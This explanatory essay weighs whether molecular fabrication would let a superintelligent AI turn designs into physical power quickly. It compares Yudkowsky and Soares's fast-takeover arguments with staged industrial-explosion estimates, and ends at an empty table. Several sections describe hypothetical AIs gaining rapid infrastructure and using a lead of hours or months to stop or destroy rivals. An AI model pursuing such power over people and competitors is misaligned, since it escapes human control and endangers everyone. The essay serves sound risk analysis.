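# Molecular fabrication as a multiplier of AI capability, and the physical limits on it

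## What molecular fabrication is, and the steps between an idea and a working product

Molecular fabrication is a proposed way of making things in which machinery controls where individual molecules react, so that each atom of the product ends up in a planned place. Other names for it are molecular manufacturing and atomically precise manufacturing. No one has built a machine that does it on a useful scale, and experts disagree about whether anyone can. When the grant-maker Open Philanthropy looked into the subject around 2015, it found little agreement on whether it was feasible, how it might be done, or when.

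Molecular fabrication comes up in debates about artificial intelligence because there is a long delay between designing something and having it. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might design new materials, medicines or weapons very quickly, but the designs would have no physical effect until somebody or something built them. Once built, a machine that could turn a data file into a finished object within hours would cut most of that delay.

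### Chemistry, the ribosome and mechanosynthesis

A chemist works with enormous numbers of molecules at once and controls them only indirectly, by choosing the ingredients, temperature and sequence of steps. Heat makes the molecules collide in a liquid, and some react when they meet at the right angle with enough energy. This works very well for small molecules and poorly for large irregular ones. The engineer K. Eric Drexler (2023), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, a later edition of a 1986 book, gives the example of a lumpy molecule with a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface. A chemist can seldom replace one particular hydrogen by stirring in a reagent, because little distinguishes that site from the other ninety-nine. Chains are easier to build. A DNA synthesis machine adds one unit, washes away the leftovers and adds the next, and the order comes out right because each growing chain has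 only one place to bond.

Living cells have a better method. The ribosome is a molecular machine, about 20 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across in bacteria, that assembles proteins from coded instructions. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes its cycle. The instructions are a strand of messenger RNA, copied from a stretch of the cell's DNA, on which each group of three chemical letters stands for one amino acid. Carrier molecules hold the amino acids, and a carrier whose own three letters match the exposed group settles into an entry site. The ribosome bonds the unfinished protein chain to the new amino acid, then moves three letters along the strand. The empty carrier leaves and the entry site is free again. A bacterial ribosome adds 15 to 40 amino acids a second and gets about one in two thousand wrong. The carriers still drift in at random, but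 the ribosome fixes where each bond forms and in what order.

Programmable assembly of molecules already happens in every cell, but the range of products is narrow. A ribosome works in water, joining some twenty kinds of amino acid end to end into a chain that folds under forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. Cells use proteins as intermediaries to make harder materials, such as bone and wood, but no cell makes diamond fibre, as Drexler concedes. The ribosome is therefore good evidence for programmable molecular machinery in general, but much weaker evidence for the stiff, dry kind that most proposals call for.

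Those proposals add mechanosynthesis, which means forming or breaking chemical bonds by mechanically moving reactive molecules into position. It uses a molecular tool, a molecule that transfers a reactive fragment to a target, or removes an atom from it, when the two are pressed together. *What is a Nanofactory?*, a page by the Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose group of researchers around Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, describes a repeating cycle in which the tool is brought up to the workpiece, transfers one or a few atoms, withdraws, and is recharged. The work would usually take place in a very high vacuum, where the tool has nothing else to react with. Laboratory experiments in 2025 and 2026 achieved single steps of this kind.

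If a machine can hold a tool over the right hydrogen atom, the chemist's problem of singling it out from a hundred disappears. The tool must be positioned to within about 0.1 nanometre, somewhat less than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms, at temperatures where every part of the machine is vibrating. Drexler (1981) argued in *Molecular engineering*, the paper that opened the field, that in typical structures these vibrations cover only a modest fraction of the distance between atoms. *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler's article in the newsletter AI Prospects, explains that the machine would constrain the motion of reactive molecules, which would then react through ordinary chemistry. Drexler complains there that the mistaken picture of tiny fingers picking up bare atoms caused years of pointless argument.

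### From one reaction to a factory

A fabricator is a machine, or a set of machines, that carries out molecular fabrication from instructions. The Nanofactory Collaboration imagines one that might fit on a desk. It would require electricity, cooling and a feedstock of simple molecules such as natural gas or acetylene. Its products would be made of diamondoid materials, which are stiff and have a dense three-dimensional network of strong bonds, as diamond, silicon carbide and sapphire do. Mechanosynthesis would make the smallest parts, and small robotic assembly lines would join these into gears, motors and computers, then join those into objects large enough to pick up.

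Such a factory needs so many machines because even a small product contains an enormous number of atoms. Open Philanthropy's list of the capabilities Drexler has proposed includes more than a million mechanosynthetic operations per second in each device, and making a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or a little less than three hours. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation places one atom, a single device performing a million operations per second would take about 1.6 trillion years to place them all. Finishing in 10,000 seconds would require about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices working in parallel.

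Building five million billion devices one at a time with a microscope is impractical, so the proposals rely on machines that make more machines. In most versions these are replicators, meaning machines or factories that can make complete copies of themselves. A ribosome is not a replicator because it cannot make its own RNA, which is about two thirds of its mass. Freitas and Merkle therefore class it as the key component of a self-replicating system. Whole cells are replicators, and a population of algae can double in less than a day on sunlight and simple nutrients. The doubling time of artificial replicators would depend on energy and heat as well as chemistry.

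A fabricator can't be copied until a first one exists. Bootstrapping means using existing tools to make a crude first fabricator, which then makes better ones. Drexler prefers to start with designed proteins or DNA structures that assemble themselves in water, and to use these to build a second generation of machines from stiffer materials. Freitas and Merkle prefer to start with instruments based on the scanning probe microscope, which can already move single atoms around on a surface. These advocates share a goal but disagree about the first step, which is some evidence that the goal is far off.

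### Origins, and a change of meaning

The first well-known account of the idea was an after-dinner talk by the physicist Richard Feynman on 29 December 1959. Feynman proposed using ordinary machinery to build smaller machinery in stages. An operator would control a set of mechanical hands at one-quarter scale, which would make hands at one-sixteenth scale, and so on, with ten copies at each stage. Feynman (1960) calculated in *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* that a billion lathes at the final scale of 1/4,000 would use less than 2 percent of the material in one full-sized lathe. He also saw nothing in physics to prevent arranging atoms one by one, as long as the arrangement was chemically stable, but he expected that by the time this could be done, chemists would be able to synthesise anything without it. The talk did not contain the word "nanotechnology", and according to Physics Today's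 *Richard Feynman, the futurists, and the nanotechnology initiative*, it was almost entirely ignored in the scientific literature until the 1980s.

Machines that handle atoms in bulk lose precision as they shrink, so Drexler's 1981 paper proposed starting instead at the molecular scale, with the machinery that biology already supplies. Chemists could not predict how a natural protein would fold, and it seemed to follow that they could not design a new one. Drexler thought this confused a scientist's problem with an engineer's, because an engineer can choose sequences that fold predictably and ignore the rest. There are about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences for a protein of 1,000 amino acids, so even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, 10⁶⁰⁰ would remain to choose from. Drexler argued that anyone who rejected the whole path had to maintain that protein design would remain impossible, that complex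 machines could not be made of proteins, or that protein machines could not build a second generation from better materials. AI has since largely removed the obstacle of protein design. Whether protein machines could build stiff ones is still an open question, and the physicist Richard Jones, whom Open Philanthropy interviewed, doubted that they could.

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* brought the idea to a wide public in 1986. It described "assemblers", programmable machines that would bond atoms in almost any stable pattern and build more assemblers. Drexler expected the technology to sweep the world within ten to fifty years, or by 2036 at the latest. He developed a more careful version in his doctoral thesis at MIT under the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), which he expanded into a technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992).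 The book starts with physical principles, such as the position errors that heat causes, and proceeds through bearings, gears and mechanical computers to a complete manufacturing system. It then considers how to get there, reasoning backward from the finished factory to smaller and softer systems that present-day chemistry might reach. The book's general method is called exploratory engineering, which means working out from known physics what a future technology could do before anyone can build it. Drexler told Open Philanthropy (2015) that *Nanosystems* aimed at a more conservative standard of proof than *Engines of Creation* and covered a smaller range of materials and applications. This difference matters because people who criticise or defend "Drexler's proposal" often do not say which of the two books they mean.

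In the early 1990s, "nanotechnology" commonly meant molecular fabrication, but it came to mean almost any work at the scale of nanometres, including carbon nanotubes, coatings and microscopes. Drexler writes in AI Prospects that others hijacked the word to fund research on inert materials. He is not a neutral source, but the budgets are consistent with his account. The US government's 2015 budget included more than $1.5 billion for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, yet Open Philanthropy found no focused federal effort towards atomically precise manufacturing. Large sums spent on "nanotechnology" are therefore poor evidence that anyone has seriously tried molecular fabrication and failed.

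### From insight to capability

One of Drexler's examples is an enzyme-like machine that builds a diamond fibre by adding layers of carbon atoms to a small spot. A team must first design the machine, then make a sample and test it, and most early designs will have to be reworked. Once a version works in a test tube, the team needs equipment to make the machine in quantity, feed it and collect the fibre. Production follows, by the ton if aerospace companies want the fibre as much as Drexler expected. The last step is deployment, when an aircraft maker has to build the fibre into a wing and show that the wing is safe.

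Faster thinking shortens some of this and leaves the rest alone. A simple formula shows the effect:

total time = (thinking time ÷ speed-up) + experiment time + building time

Here "building time" covers tools, production and deployment. Suppose a programme takes ten years at human speed, six spent on thinking and four on physical work.

| Speed of thinking | Speed of physical work | Total time | Overall gain |
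|---|---|---|---|
| normal | normal | 10 years | none |
| 100 times faster | normal | 4.06 years | about 2.5 times |
| normal | 10 times faster | 6.4 years | about 1.6 times |
| 100 times faster | 10 times faster | 0.46 years | about 22 times |

An AI that thinks a hundred times faster than people finishes the programme only about two and a half times sooner. At 10,000 times human speed, the total falls only from 4.06 years to just over 4.0, a saving of about three weeks. But if the physical work also goes ten times faster, the programme takes less than six months. Fabrication amplifies insight in the sense that the two gains together are far larger than either alone. It would do this by making prototypes on the spot, which Open Philanthropy expected to speed up the cycle of design and test, and by making the production equipment in the same way. Fabrication also depends on fast design. Where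 fabrication is cheap, design may become the largest cost, which is why the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes molecular nanotechnology, took an early interest in machines that could design products thousands of times faster than human teams.

The formula is crude because it treats thinking and physical work as separate quantities. Better thinking can make some experiments unnecessary, and a surprising result can require more thinking. Faster manufacturing also can't speed up some physical work, such as waiting for patients in a drug trial to respond.

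Bootstrapping imposes a harder restriction, because a fabricator cannot speed up the construction of the first fabricator. If the ten-year programme in the table is the one that produces that first machine, a fast-thinking AI still needs 4.06 years for it, and only later programmes can come down to 0.46 years. The wait for the first fabricator then depends on whether the physical work takes four years, four weeks or forty years.

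There are three views on that question. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would be lethal to humanity, write in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, that it would need some physical experiments but that these would not hinder it much. The research organisation Forethought expects an "industrial explosion" that takes years. It expects AI to direct human workers first, then robots to build more robots, with molecular fabrication arriving late in the process, if at all. Richard Jones, in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* on the blog Soft Machines, sees "a huge gap in the implementation pathway", and those who share this doubt expect decades of laboratory work, or failure.

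## The case that a superintelligent AI would turn ideas into physical power quickly

Yudkowsky has argued since at least 2008 that the wait for a first fabricator could be very short. His argument in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), begins with the slowness of the human brain. The fastest neurons fire about a thousand times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres a second, half a millionth of the speed of light. Each operation at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, uses more than a million times the minimum energy that physics allows for an ordinary computing step at room temperature. Yudkowsky concluded that a machine the size of a brain could run a human-like mind a million times faster, so that it did a year's thinking in about 31 seconds.

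### A fast mind with slow hands

In his chapter, Yudkowsky argues that it is a failure of imagination to think a fast mind would still have to wait for human hands. He imagines a human civilisation shut in a box and able to affect the outside world only through mechanical arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre a second. Its engineers would put all their ingenuity into getting faster arms. An AI in a similar position would look for what he called rapid infrastructure, meaning any way of changing the physical world on a large scale in a short time.

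Molecular machinery suits this purpose because its basic operations are fast. Molecules interact in about a femtosecond to a picosecond (10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² seconds), and Drexler's proposed manipulators would perform over a million operations a second. To a mind running a million times faster than ours, each of those operations would seem to take about a second, roughly as long as a hand movement seems to us. Raw material would also be plentiful, because atoms of the same kind are interchangeable and the surroundings already contain an enormous supply of these precise, ready-made parts. Machines that could assemble them into copies of themselves could multiply from a tiny initial quantity to industrial scale.

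Yudkowsky imagined a route from designed proteins to molecular machinery, with each generation of machines building a better one. He guessed that this might take about a week from the moment the AI could design proteins to order. If the AI thought a million times faster than a human, it could do about 19,000 years of human thinking in that week.

Yudkowsky presented the week as something he had merely thought of, not as an estimate from data. In the same chapter, he warned that every added detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. His main claim was that a mind with millennia to think would find some route at least as good, and would switch to another if one were blocked. This makes the argument hard to refute by attacking any single route, but also hard to test. The argument still assumes that the necessary physical work fits into a week.

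AI systems can now design working proteins, which partly meets the starting condition of Yudkowsky's scenario, but no fabricator followed within a week. This doesn't refute the scenario, because those systems are not general minds running at a million times human speed. But it suggests that much of the difficulty lies after protein design.

Part of the chapter also sets a standard for safety engineering rather than making a forecast. Yudkowsky wanted designers to assume that an AI might gain enormous power, so that they would reject any design that was safe only while the AI stayed weak. He thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, but he warned against inferring what an AI would want from what it could do. A benevolent AI with molecular machinery would have the same power, and might use it to make living cells programmable and so eliminate most disease.

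### Biology as a lower bound

Yudkowsky and Soares made a fuller argument for feasibility in 2025, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue from machinery that already exists in living things rather than from one imagined route. A flow of protons turns a rotor in ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes most of a cell's chemical fuel. Kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo along fibres, takes up to 200 steps a second. Algae copy themselves using sunlight, and ribosomes assemble proteins from genetic instructions. Physics therefore permits molecular motors, programmable assembly and solar-powered replication, and Yudkowsky and Soares treat what cells do as a minimum that engineers should eventually exceed.

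Yudkowsky and Soares argue that biology and rough physics can be a good guide to what engineers will later achieve, and they support this with another calculation from Feynman's 1959 talk. Feynman knew that DNA uses about fifty atoms to store one bit of information. Allowing a hundred, he calculated that all the books in the world, about 10¹⁵ bits, would fit into a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide. At the time, computers filled rooms. The storage element in a modern two-terabyte memory card is 0.6 millimetres on a side and holds about one fifty-seventh of those 10¹⁵ bits.

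It is a good example, though they chose it with hindsight. Reaching the memory card's density took more than sixty years and a worldwide industry, and the card is still much less dense than Feynman's cube. DNA showed Feynman that such dense storage was possible, but not when engineers would achieve it or what they would have to invent first. Cells are limited in the same way as evidence about fabricators.

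### Why evolution would miss strong materials

*If Anyone Builds It* uses the way natural selection searches to explain why billions of years of evolution did not produce much better molecular machinery, if such machinery is possible. The search is slow. A mutation that increases reproduction by a fraction *s* takes roughly 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread through a population of *N*. With a large advantage of 3 percent and a population of 100,000, that is 768 generations, and the mutation has only about a 6 percent chance of spreading instead of dying out.

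Evolution also has to start from what is already there. Each new feature begins as a copying error in an older design, so selection can't jump to a very different design or make several changes together when each is useless alone. Five genes that each occur in a tenth of a population will occur together in only one organism in 100,000. For example, a nerve that links a giraffe's brain to its throat runs down the neck, around the main artery of the heart and back up, about fifteen feet in all. The equivalent route in fish was direct, and no single mutation could straighten it out as necks got longer, whereas an engineer could move the nerve on a drawing in a minute.

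Yudkowsky and Soares apply this reasoning to materials. Weak forces hold a folded protein in shape, which helps evolution because a random change often produces a slightly different protein that still works. A random change to a structure held together by strong bonds would seldom have such a mild effect. Living things can still form strong bonds, however. A carbon-carbon bond in diamond has an energy of about half an attojoule (an attojoule is 10⁻¹⁸ joules), and the bonds that link lignin, the stiffening material in wood, are individually about as strong. Diamond is far stronger than wood mainly because its bonds are dense and regular.

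Yudkowsky and Soares also point to cases where engineering already outperforms biology. Aircraft carry loads ten thousand times heavier than any bird can, at more than ten times the speed. In 1998 Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell, a diamond or sapphire pressure vessel about a thousandth of a millimetre across. He calculated that it could hold gas at 1,000 atmospheres with a hundredfold safety margin, and deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. Nobody can build it, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this exact design might not work. They cite it to show how far engineering may be able to surpass biology.

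This is a good reply to the argument that diamond machinery must be impossible because nature has none, but it doesn't show that the machinery can be built. Engineers made aircraft with existing tools and parts large enough to see and handle, whereas building fabricators would first require tools that nobody has.

### Proteins as a bridge

Yudkowsky and Soares identify the main obstacle as a lack of manipulators small and precise enough to build such structures. Like Drexler, they propose starting with proteins. Machines made by ribosomes might make smaller and more precise tools, which might then build devices from stiffer materials. They consider it almost certain that some possible genome would produce, directly or indirectly, tiny arms that position individual atoms. They argue that no organism has evolved such an arm because it would be useless until complete, and evolution keeps only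 what is useful at every stage.

Diamond suits the later machines because it is the stiffest material available, as MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* explains, and a stiff arm moves less when heat shakes it. Standard physics gives the size of the wobble:

typical wobble = √(*k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ÷ stiffness)

Here *T* is the absolute temperature and *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. An arm a hundred times stiffer wobbles a tenth as much. The first arms would be made of protein, which is soft, so they would wobble a good deal and would still have to make parts stiffer than themselves.

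The target machines could be small. One of Drexler's published gear designs has about 3,500 atoms, whereas haemoglobin has around 10,000 and a ribosome over 100,000. *If Anyone Builds It* also mentions a manipulator arm that Drexler had sketched with millions of atoms. A later atom-by-atom design needed only 2,596. But an arm with so few atoms could still be hard to make. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that a flawless one-kilogram sphere of diamond is easy to describe and much harder to synthesise.

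Cells already use proteins to make bone and wood, but no protein assembles these materials atom by atom in a pattern chosen beforehand. The claim that proteins could lead to diamond-like machinery is an inference, and critics such as the pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, have challenged the idea that AI could soon build such machinery.

### A mostly cognitive problem

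The claim about speed, unlike the claim about possibility, depends on the judgement that getting from today's tools to advanced molecular machinery is mostly a matter of thinking. *If Anyone Builds It* offers this judgement as a best guess. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence running on existing computer hardware to think at least 10,000 times faster than people, and they don't expect the testing phase to be very long. An AI might need fewer tests than human scientists if it simulated more and learned more from each result.

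At 10,000 times human speed, a century of human thinking would take less than four days. Physical work would then take up nearly all of the time needed to build a first fabricator, and the supplement contains little direct evidence about that work.

Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to the history of technology. Engineering needs only one successful design, even if a thousand others fail, and people who declared a feat impossible have often been wrong when physics allowed it. They fairly add that these sceptics were often right to expect a longer wait than the keenest optimists did. This history suggests that molecular fabrication is possible eventually, but not that it would come quickly. For that, they have to argue that superintelligence would break the pattern of long waits.

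In 2008, Yudkowsky pointed out a weakness in the engineering case. He wrote that Drexler's *Nanosystems* was properly cautious everywhere he could see except about debugging. Drexler had assumed that a faulty part would fail at once, visibly and without side effects. Yudkowsky compared this with software, where programmers control every bit but still need an immense amount of work to make a program do what they want. An AI might be far better at finding faults, but some faults only show up when the machine runs.

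### Would one group outgrow everyone?

That remark comes from a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which took place in blog posts in late 2008 and was later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They argued mainly about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, and "foom" is their word for a sudden, runaway improvement. Several posts are about whether a group with early fabricators could outgrow the rest of the world on its own.

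In "Total Nano Domination," Yudkowsky observed that people use computers to design better computers, yet no company or country has used that loop to get far ahead of everyone else. He attributed this to firms getting most of the progress they use from outside. If a firm produces only 1 percent of the progress it relies on, a 50 percent improvement in its own work raises the total by half a percent. A software company buys its chips and electricity from others and cannot improve either. A molecular factory could make its own solar cells from atoms in its surroundings, so its improvements would affect nearly the whole chain of production.

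Yudkowsky described such loops with a number *k*, borrowed from nuclear reactors, which is the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. If *k* is below 1, the process fades, and one initial improvement produces 1/(1 − *k*) in all, counting itself. That total is two when *k* is 0.5 and ten when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is above 1, the process keeps growing until something outside it runs short. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter contrasted a *k* of 0.9994, which gives a total of about 1,700 improvements, with a *k* of 1.0006, for which the total has no mathematical limit. Bringing suppliers in-house raises *k*, though nobody has measured *k* for a molecular factory.

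Yudkowsky conceded in the same post that self-replication comes in degrees. A factory might make 25, 50 or 99 percent of its own parts and still have to buy one last expensive chip. He allowed that if twenty-five countries were competing and sharing some of their results, perhaps none of them would achieve self-replication suddenly. The owner of replicators would also need tested designs for useful products and some way to govern, and without these a week's lead might not be nearly enough. He was willing to believe that progress would be smooth and gradual, mainly because design would remain difficult after manufacturing became easy.

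Hanson doubted that the factory would be self-sufficient. His reply, "Dreams of Autarky", drew on a 1999 essay and argued that futurists imagined too much autarky, or living without trade. They pictured space colonies, factories and AIs as small tribes that make everything they need, although the real economy has become more interdependent as it has grown richer. Drexler's factory would have to fit the whole manufacturing process into a single device, including quality control, waste handling and error recovery. Hanson accepted that small isolated groups were becoming more capable, but argued that groups that trade were too, and remained far ahead.

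Hanson's later "Whither Manufacturing?" compares large plants with local ones. In plants that process bulk materials, output rises roughly with volume and cost with surface area, so a plant with eight times the output costs about four times as much. Local plants save on transport and can offer more variety. Which advantage is greater depends on many details, and Hanson saw no general law that production becomes more local. He also noted that manufacturers often don't know exactly how they achieve the quality they do, which makes their work hard to automate.

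Yudkowsky agreed that automation would probably increase step by step, as it had in DNA sequencing. But he thought it could go much further in a molecular factory, because the factory would be a closed system like the inside of a computer chip, where no person checks each operation. He added that most computers do their work on general-purpose processors and don't send hard tasks to specialised ones. Hanson answered that automation differs from self-sufficiency, because each group could automate one part of production and ship its output to the others.

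Hanson's remark that Drexler's factory would need far better AI than existed in 1999 doesn't count against an argument that assumes a superintelligence. His point about trade still applies, because even a brilliant AI would save effort by buying goods that other people already make cheaply. But someone who wants power may accept waste that a business would not. The factory can be inefficient as long as it grows faster than everyone else while making its own chips, tools and spare parts. Neither side in 2008 had figures for how much making these would slow it down.

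The two also disagreed about how intelligent to assume the AI would be. Yudkowsky thought that a few designed proteins might be enough to start from, because ribosomes are already fairly general factories. Hanson replied that this assumed extreme intelligence, since a week-old AI that had had almost no visible effect on the world would need to know how to turn a few proteins into an industry stronger than everyone else's.

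### Why a few months could matter

Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI with a lead of "mere months" in molecular fabrication could plausibly destroy all its competitors, human or artificial. Because growth compounds, if two groups start with the same number of machines and grow at the same rate, the one that started earlier will have 2^(lead ÷ doubling time) times as many machines as the other.

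| Doubling time | Advantage from a one-week lead | Advantage from a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | under 0.1 percent | under 1 percent |
| 1 year | about 1 percent | about 19 percent |
| 1 month | about 17 percent | 8 times as much |
| 1 week | twice as much | about 8,000 times as much |

Three months matter far more in an economy that doubles every week than in one that doubles every couple of decades. The supplement mentions doubling times of an hour.

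The table overstates the leader's advantage, because a group with the first fabricator would be competing against industries that already exist. Growing from a trillionth of a gram of machinery to a million tonnes takes about eighty doublings, or a year and a half at one doubling a week. A three-month lead covers all eighty only if each takes about 27 hours or less. A lead of a few months would therefore be decisive only if replication were very fast and there were enough energy and raw material to keep the growth going.

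Yudkowsky had described the same possibility in his 2008 chapter as a first-mover effect, in which the future depends mainly on whichever mind crosses some threshold first. In one of his examples, an AI gets molecular machinery six hours before its rival and uses it to stop the rival's research. A lead that short could be enough only if the AI could act before its rival had the means to respond. If the first AI were friendly, it might use its lead to prevent a hostile one from arising.

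Hanson objected to this way of thinking in "Total Tech Wars". He argued that people can describe any big technology as a war in which one side takes everything, and that if enough of them believe it, they stop trading and sharing, and the belief comes true. He pointed to many wasteful projects that governments funded because they thought they had to win some technological race. He thought anyone who claimed that a particular technology was far more dangerous in this respect than all earlier ones needed a very good argument, and he had not yet seen one.

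Yudkowsky replied by distinguishing three situations. Progress may be smooth enough that nobody dominates even if nobody shares. It may be steep, so that one party pulls ahead through compound growth unless the leaders share what they know. Or it may contain cliffs, where a single discovery lets one party take over despite earlier sharing. He thought that molecular fabrication was probably steep and that AI had cliffs. On this view, fabrication alone would not let one group take over, because an agreement to share could prevent it. He was worried about an AI that had fabrication when no one else did and expected to gain more from taking over than from trading.

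He did think fabrication would make every rivalry less stable. When a laboratory announces a 50 percent better battery today, usually nothing changes for years, because somebody has to build a factory first, and many such announcements never lead to a product. If every country could rebuild its equipment within minutes of receiving a new design, the same announcement could start a military crisis. That would make it harder to sustain Hanson's hope that rivals would keep trading, even if they all began as equals.

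Yudkowsky and Soares's wider case doesn't depend on molecular fabrication. The AI in their book's takeover scenario has no general ability to build things atom by atom, and they think humanity would lose to a superintelligence even if no single technology could give it an immediate victory. If Anyone Builds It discusses fabrication in its supplement to illustrate how far human technology may be from physical limits. They add that a superintelligence would probably have some overwhelming technological advantage anyway, and might find something quicker that nobody has thought of. Showing that fabricators are impossible would therefore remove their most detailed example of a fast route to physical power without refuting their view of AI. An AI without such a route would have to work, at least for a time, through existing factories, machines and people.

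## The case that physical capability would grow in stages, over years

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) ask how fast production could grow if AI could do all the thinking that goes into making things but had no fabricator and no quick way to get one. They expect three stages. AI systems would first direct human workers, then run factories in which robots build more robots, and finally build things with nanotechnology (machines on a molecular scale). Molecular fabrication comes at the end of this process, rather than at the beginning as in Yudkowsky's scenario.

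Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start later than the rapid improvement of AI, because physical tasks are harder to automate than cognitive ones. They also expect it to go more slowly. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. For robots, they estimate a doubling time of one to four years. Each round of improvement also takes longer for robots, because better robots need new production lines, while training a new AI system takes months.

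### Better-directed workers

The AI-directed labour stage needs no new machinery. AI systems would tell people what to do and how, so that an average worker performed nearly as well as the best do now. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that individual workers would become about twice as productive, better-run firms would get about three times as much done, and the number of people in manual work would double as AI takes over office jobs. Multiplied together, these gains come to a factor of 12, which they round to a tenfold rise in physical output within a few years.

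The figure for individual workers comes from studies of mostly manual jobs. In one, a worker one standard deviation above average produced 1.2 times as much as the average worker. If output follows a bell curve, a worker three standard deviations above average, about the best in 740, produces 1.6 times as much. A similar study gives 1.9 times. For firms, three papers imply that an improvement of two standard deviations would multiply productivity by 1.7 to 3.7.

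All three gains are doubtful, though not all in the same direction. One reader of the article objected that workers' output may not follow a bell curve. If a few workers are many times better than the rest, copying their methods would bring a larger gain. Another pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so moving people out of offices could not double the number of manual workers. The tripling from better-run firms looks high beside the figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026) by Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). He uses US data in which a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 percent more out of the same inputs than an average plant. He attributes only about a third of the spread to things that AI could plausibly improve, such as management and worker education, which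 implies a gain of about 17 percent. The studies behind the two estimates may not measure quite the same thing, but the estimates are very far apart.

### How long robots would take to double

People can only work so fast, however well an AI directs them. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect demand for more output to lead to robots that can do every physical job, including making robots. The robots, factories and machines would together form one large replicator. The world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate the doubling time once robots make robots. Both methods assume today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run it.

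One method compares what a factory is worth with what it makes:

doubling time ≈ value of the factory's physical capital ÷ value it adds in a year

A billion-dollar factory that adds half a billion dollars of value a year would take two years to produce its own worth. Davidson and Hadshar's figures for US manufacturing in 2022, $5.4 trillion of capital and $2.6 trillion of value added, give about 2.1 years. If each new machine went to work as soon as it was finished, compounding would cut this to about 1.4 years. (Davidson and Hadshar write "billion" for both figures, but they must mean trillion, since $2.6 billion would be about $8 per American. The ratio is the same either way. They also print the formula, capital divided by annual value added, upside down, but their examples use it correctly.)

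Davidson and Hadshar then suppose that AI could run the factories well enough to shorten the time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. This correction relies on the same gains from better workers and better-run firms as the tenfold figure, so anyone who doubts those gains should expect a time closer to the uncorrected number.

The other method is to estimate how long a robot would take to earn back the cost of building it. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) contains a simple version. A robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour does about $260,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $30,000, it pays for itself in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar's version gives five months, but they regard it as too simple, since a robot can't make another robot without factories and machinery. They lengthen the estimate to between one and two years,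 then halve it, assuming that half of what a robot costs today pays for human thinking that AI would do almost for free. They put less weight on this method.

Davidson and Hadshar call the calculation a preliminary sketch and admit that it is "hard to make substantive claims" about speed when so many assumptions are involved. Their article also gives inconsistent estimates of the first doubling time, around a year in one place and a few years in another.

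Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also estimates a doubling time of about a year, but from much more detailed data. The US government publishes tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from every other, and of the equipment each one holds. Binder applies the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the mix of industries that grows fastest when all output goes into making more capital. With equipment running at wartime intensity, the growth rate is 0.79 a year, or a doubling every ten or eleven months. Allowing six months to put up buildings lengthens that to about thirteen months. Making robots and computer chips ten times as expensive doesn't change the answer much, because most of the capital consists of other things, such as machine tools and metalworks.

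The two estimates agree, which is reassuring, but they are not fully independent. Both use US data and assume that AI and robots can do every job in production. Binder also helped bring the capital-to-output method to Davidson and Hadshar's attention, and Davidson commented on Binder's work. A forum post sharing Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, raised the more basic objection that such analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is.

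The yearly doubling also applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes a lot of consumer goods and very few robots, and Binder calculates that it would need several years to double its overall production. Electricity supply would double in about four years and again in the next two. A fourfold increase over six years is hard to reconcile with a tenfold rise in output within a few years. Davidson and Hadshar could reply that well-run factories waste less electricity, but the reduction would have to be very large.

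The need for advanced chips might slow growth further. One reader of Binder's work thought chips could well be the bottleneck, since chip-making is very complex and has long lead times. Binder was sceptical, because chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, but he had not studied the question in detail.

If industry doubled every year, a group two years ahead of an otherwise equal rival would have four times as much industry, but a lead of a few months would give it little advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about short leads therefore doesn't apply to the early robot factories.

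### How the growth would speed up

Davidson and Hadshar expect doubling times to shorten because people usually find cheaper ways to make a thing as they make more of it. If robots cost half as much to build, the same factories can turn out twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. In the hardware industries for which they found data, costs halved after production doubled 1 to 2.5 times. In energy industries this took 2 to 10 doublings, and in the economy as a whole about 3. They chose a range of 1 to 5 doublings for robots.

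This makes growth accelerate sharply. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take a year and a half, the next three take nine months, and so on. If this continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into six years, so physical limits have to stop it at some point. The table shows how long the doubling time would take to fall from a year to just under a week.

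| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Time until stock doubles weekly | Growth in the stock by then |
|---|---|---|
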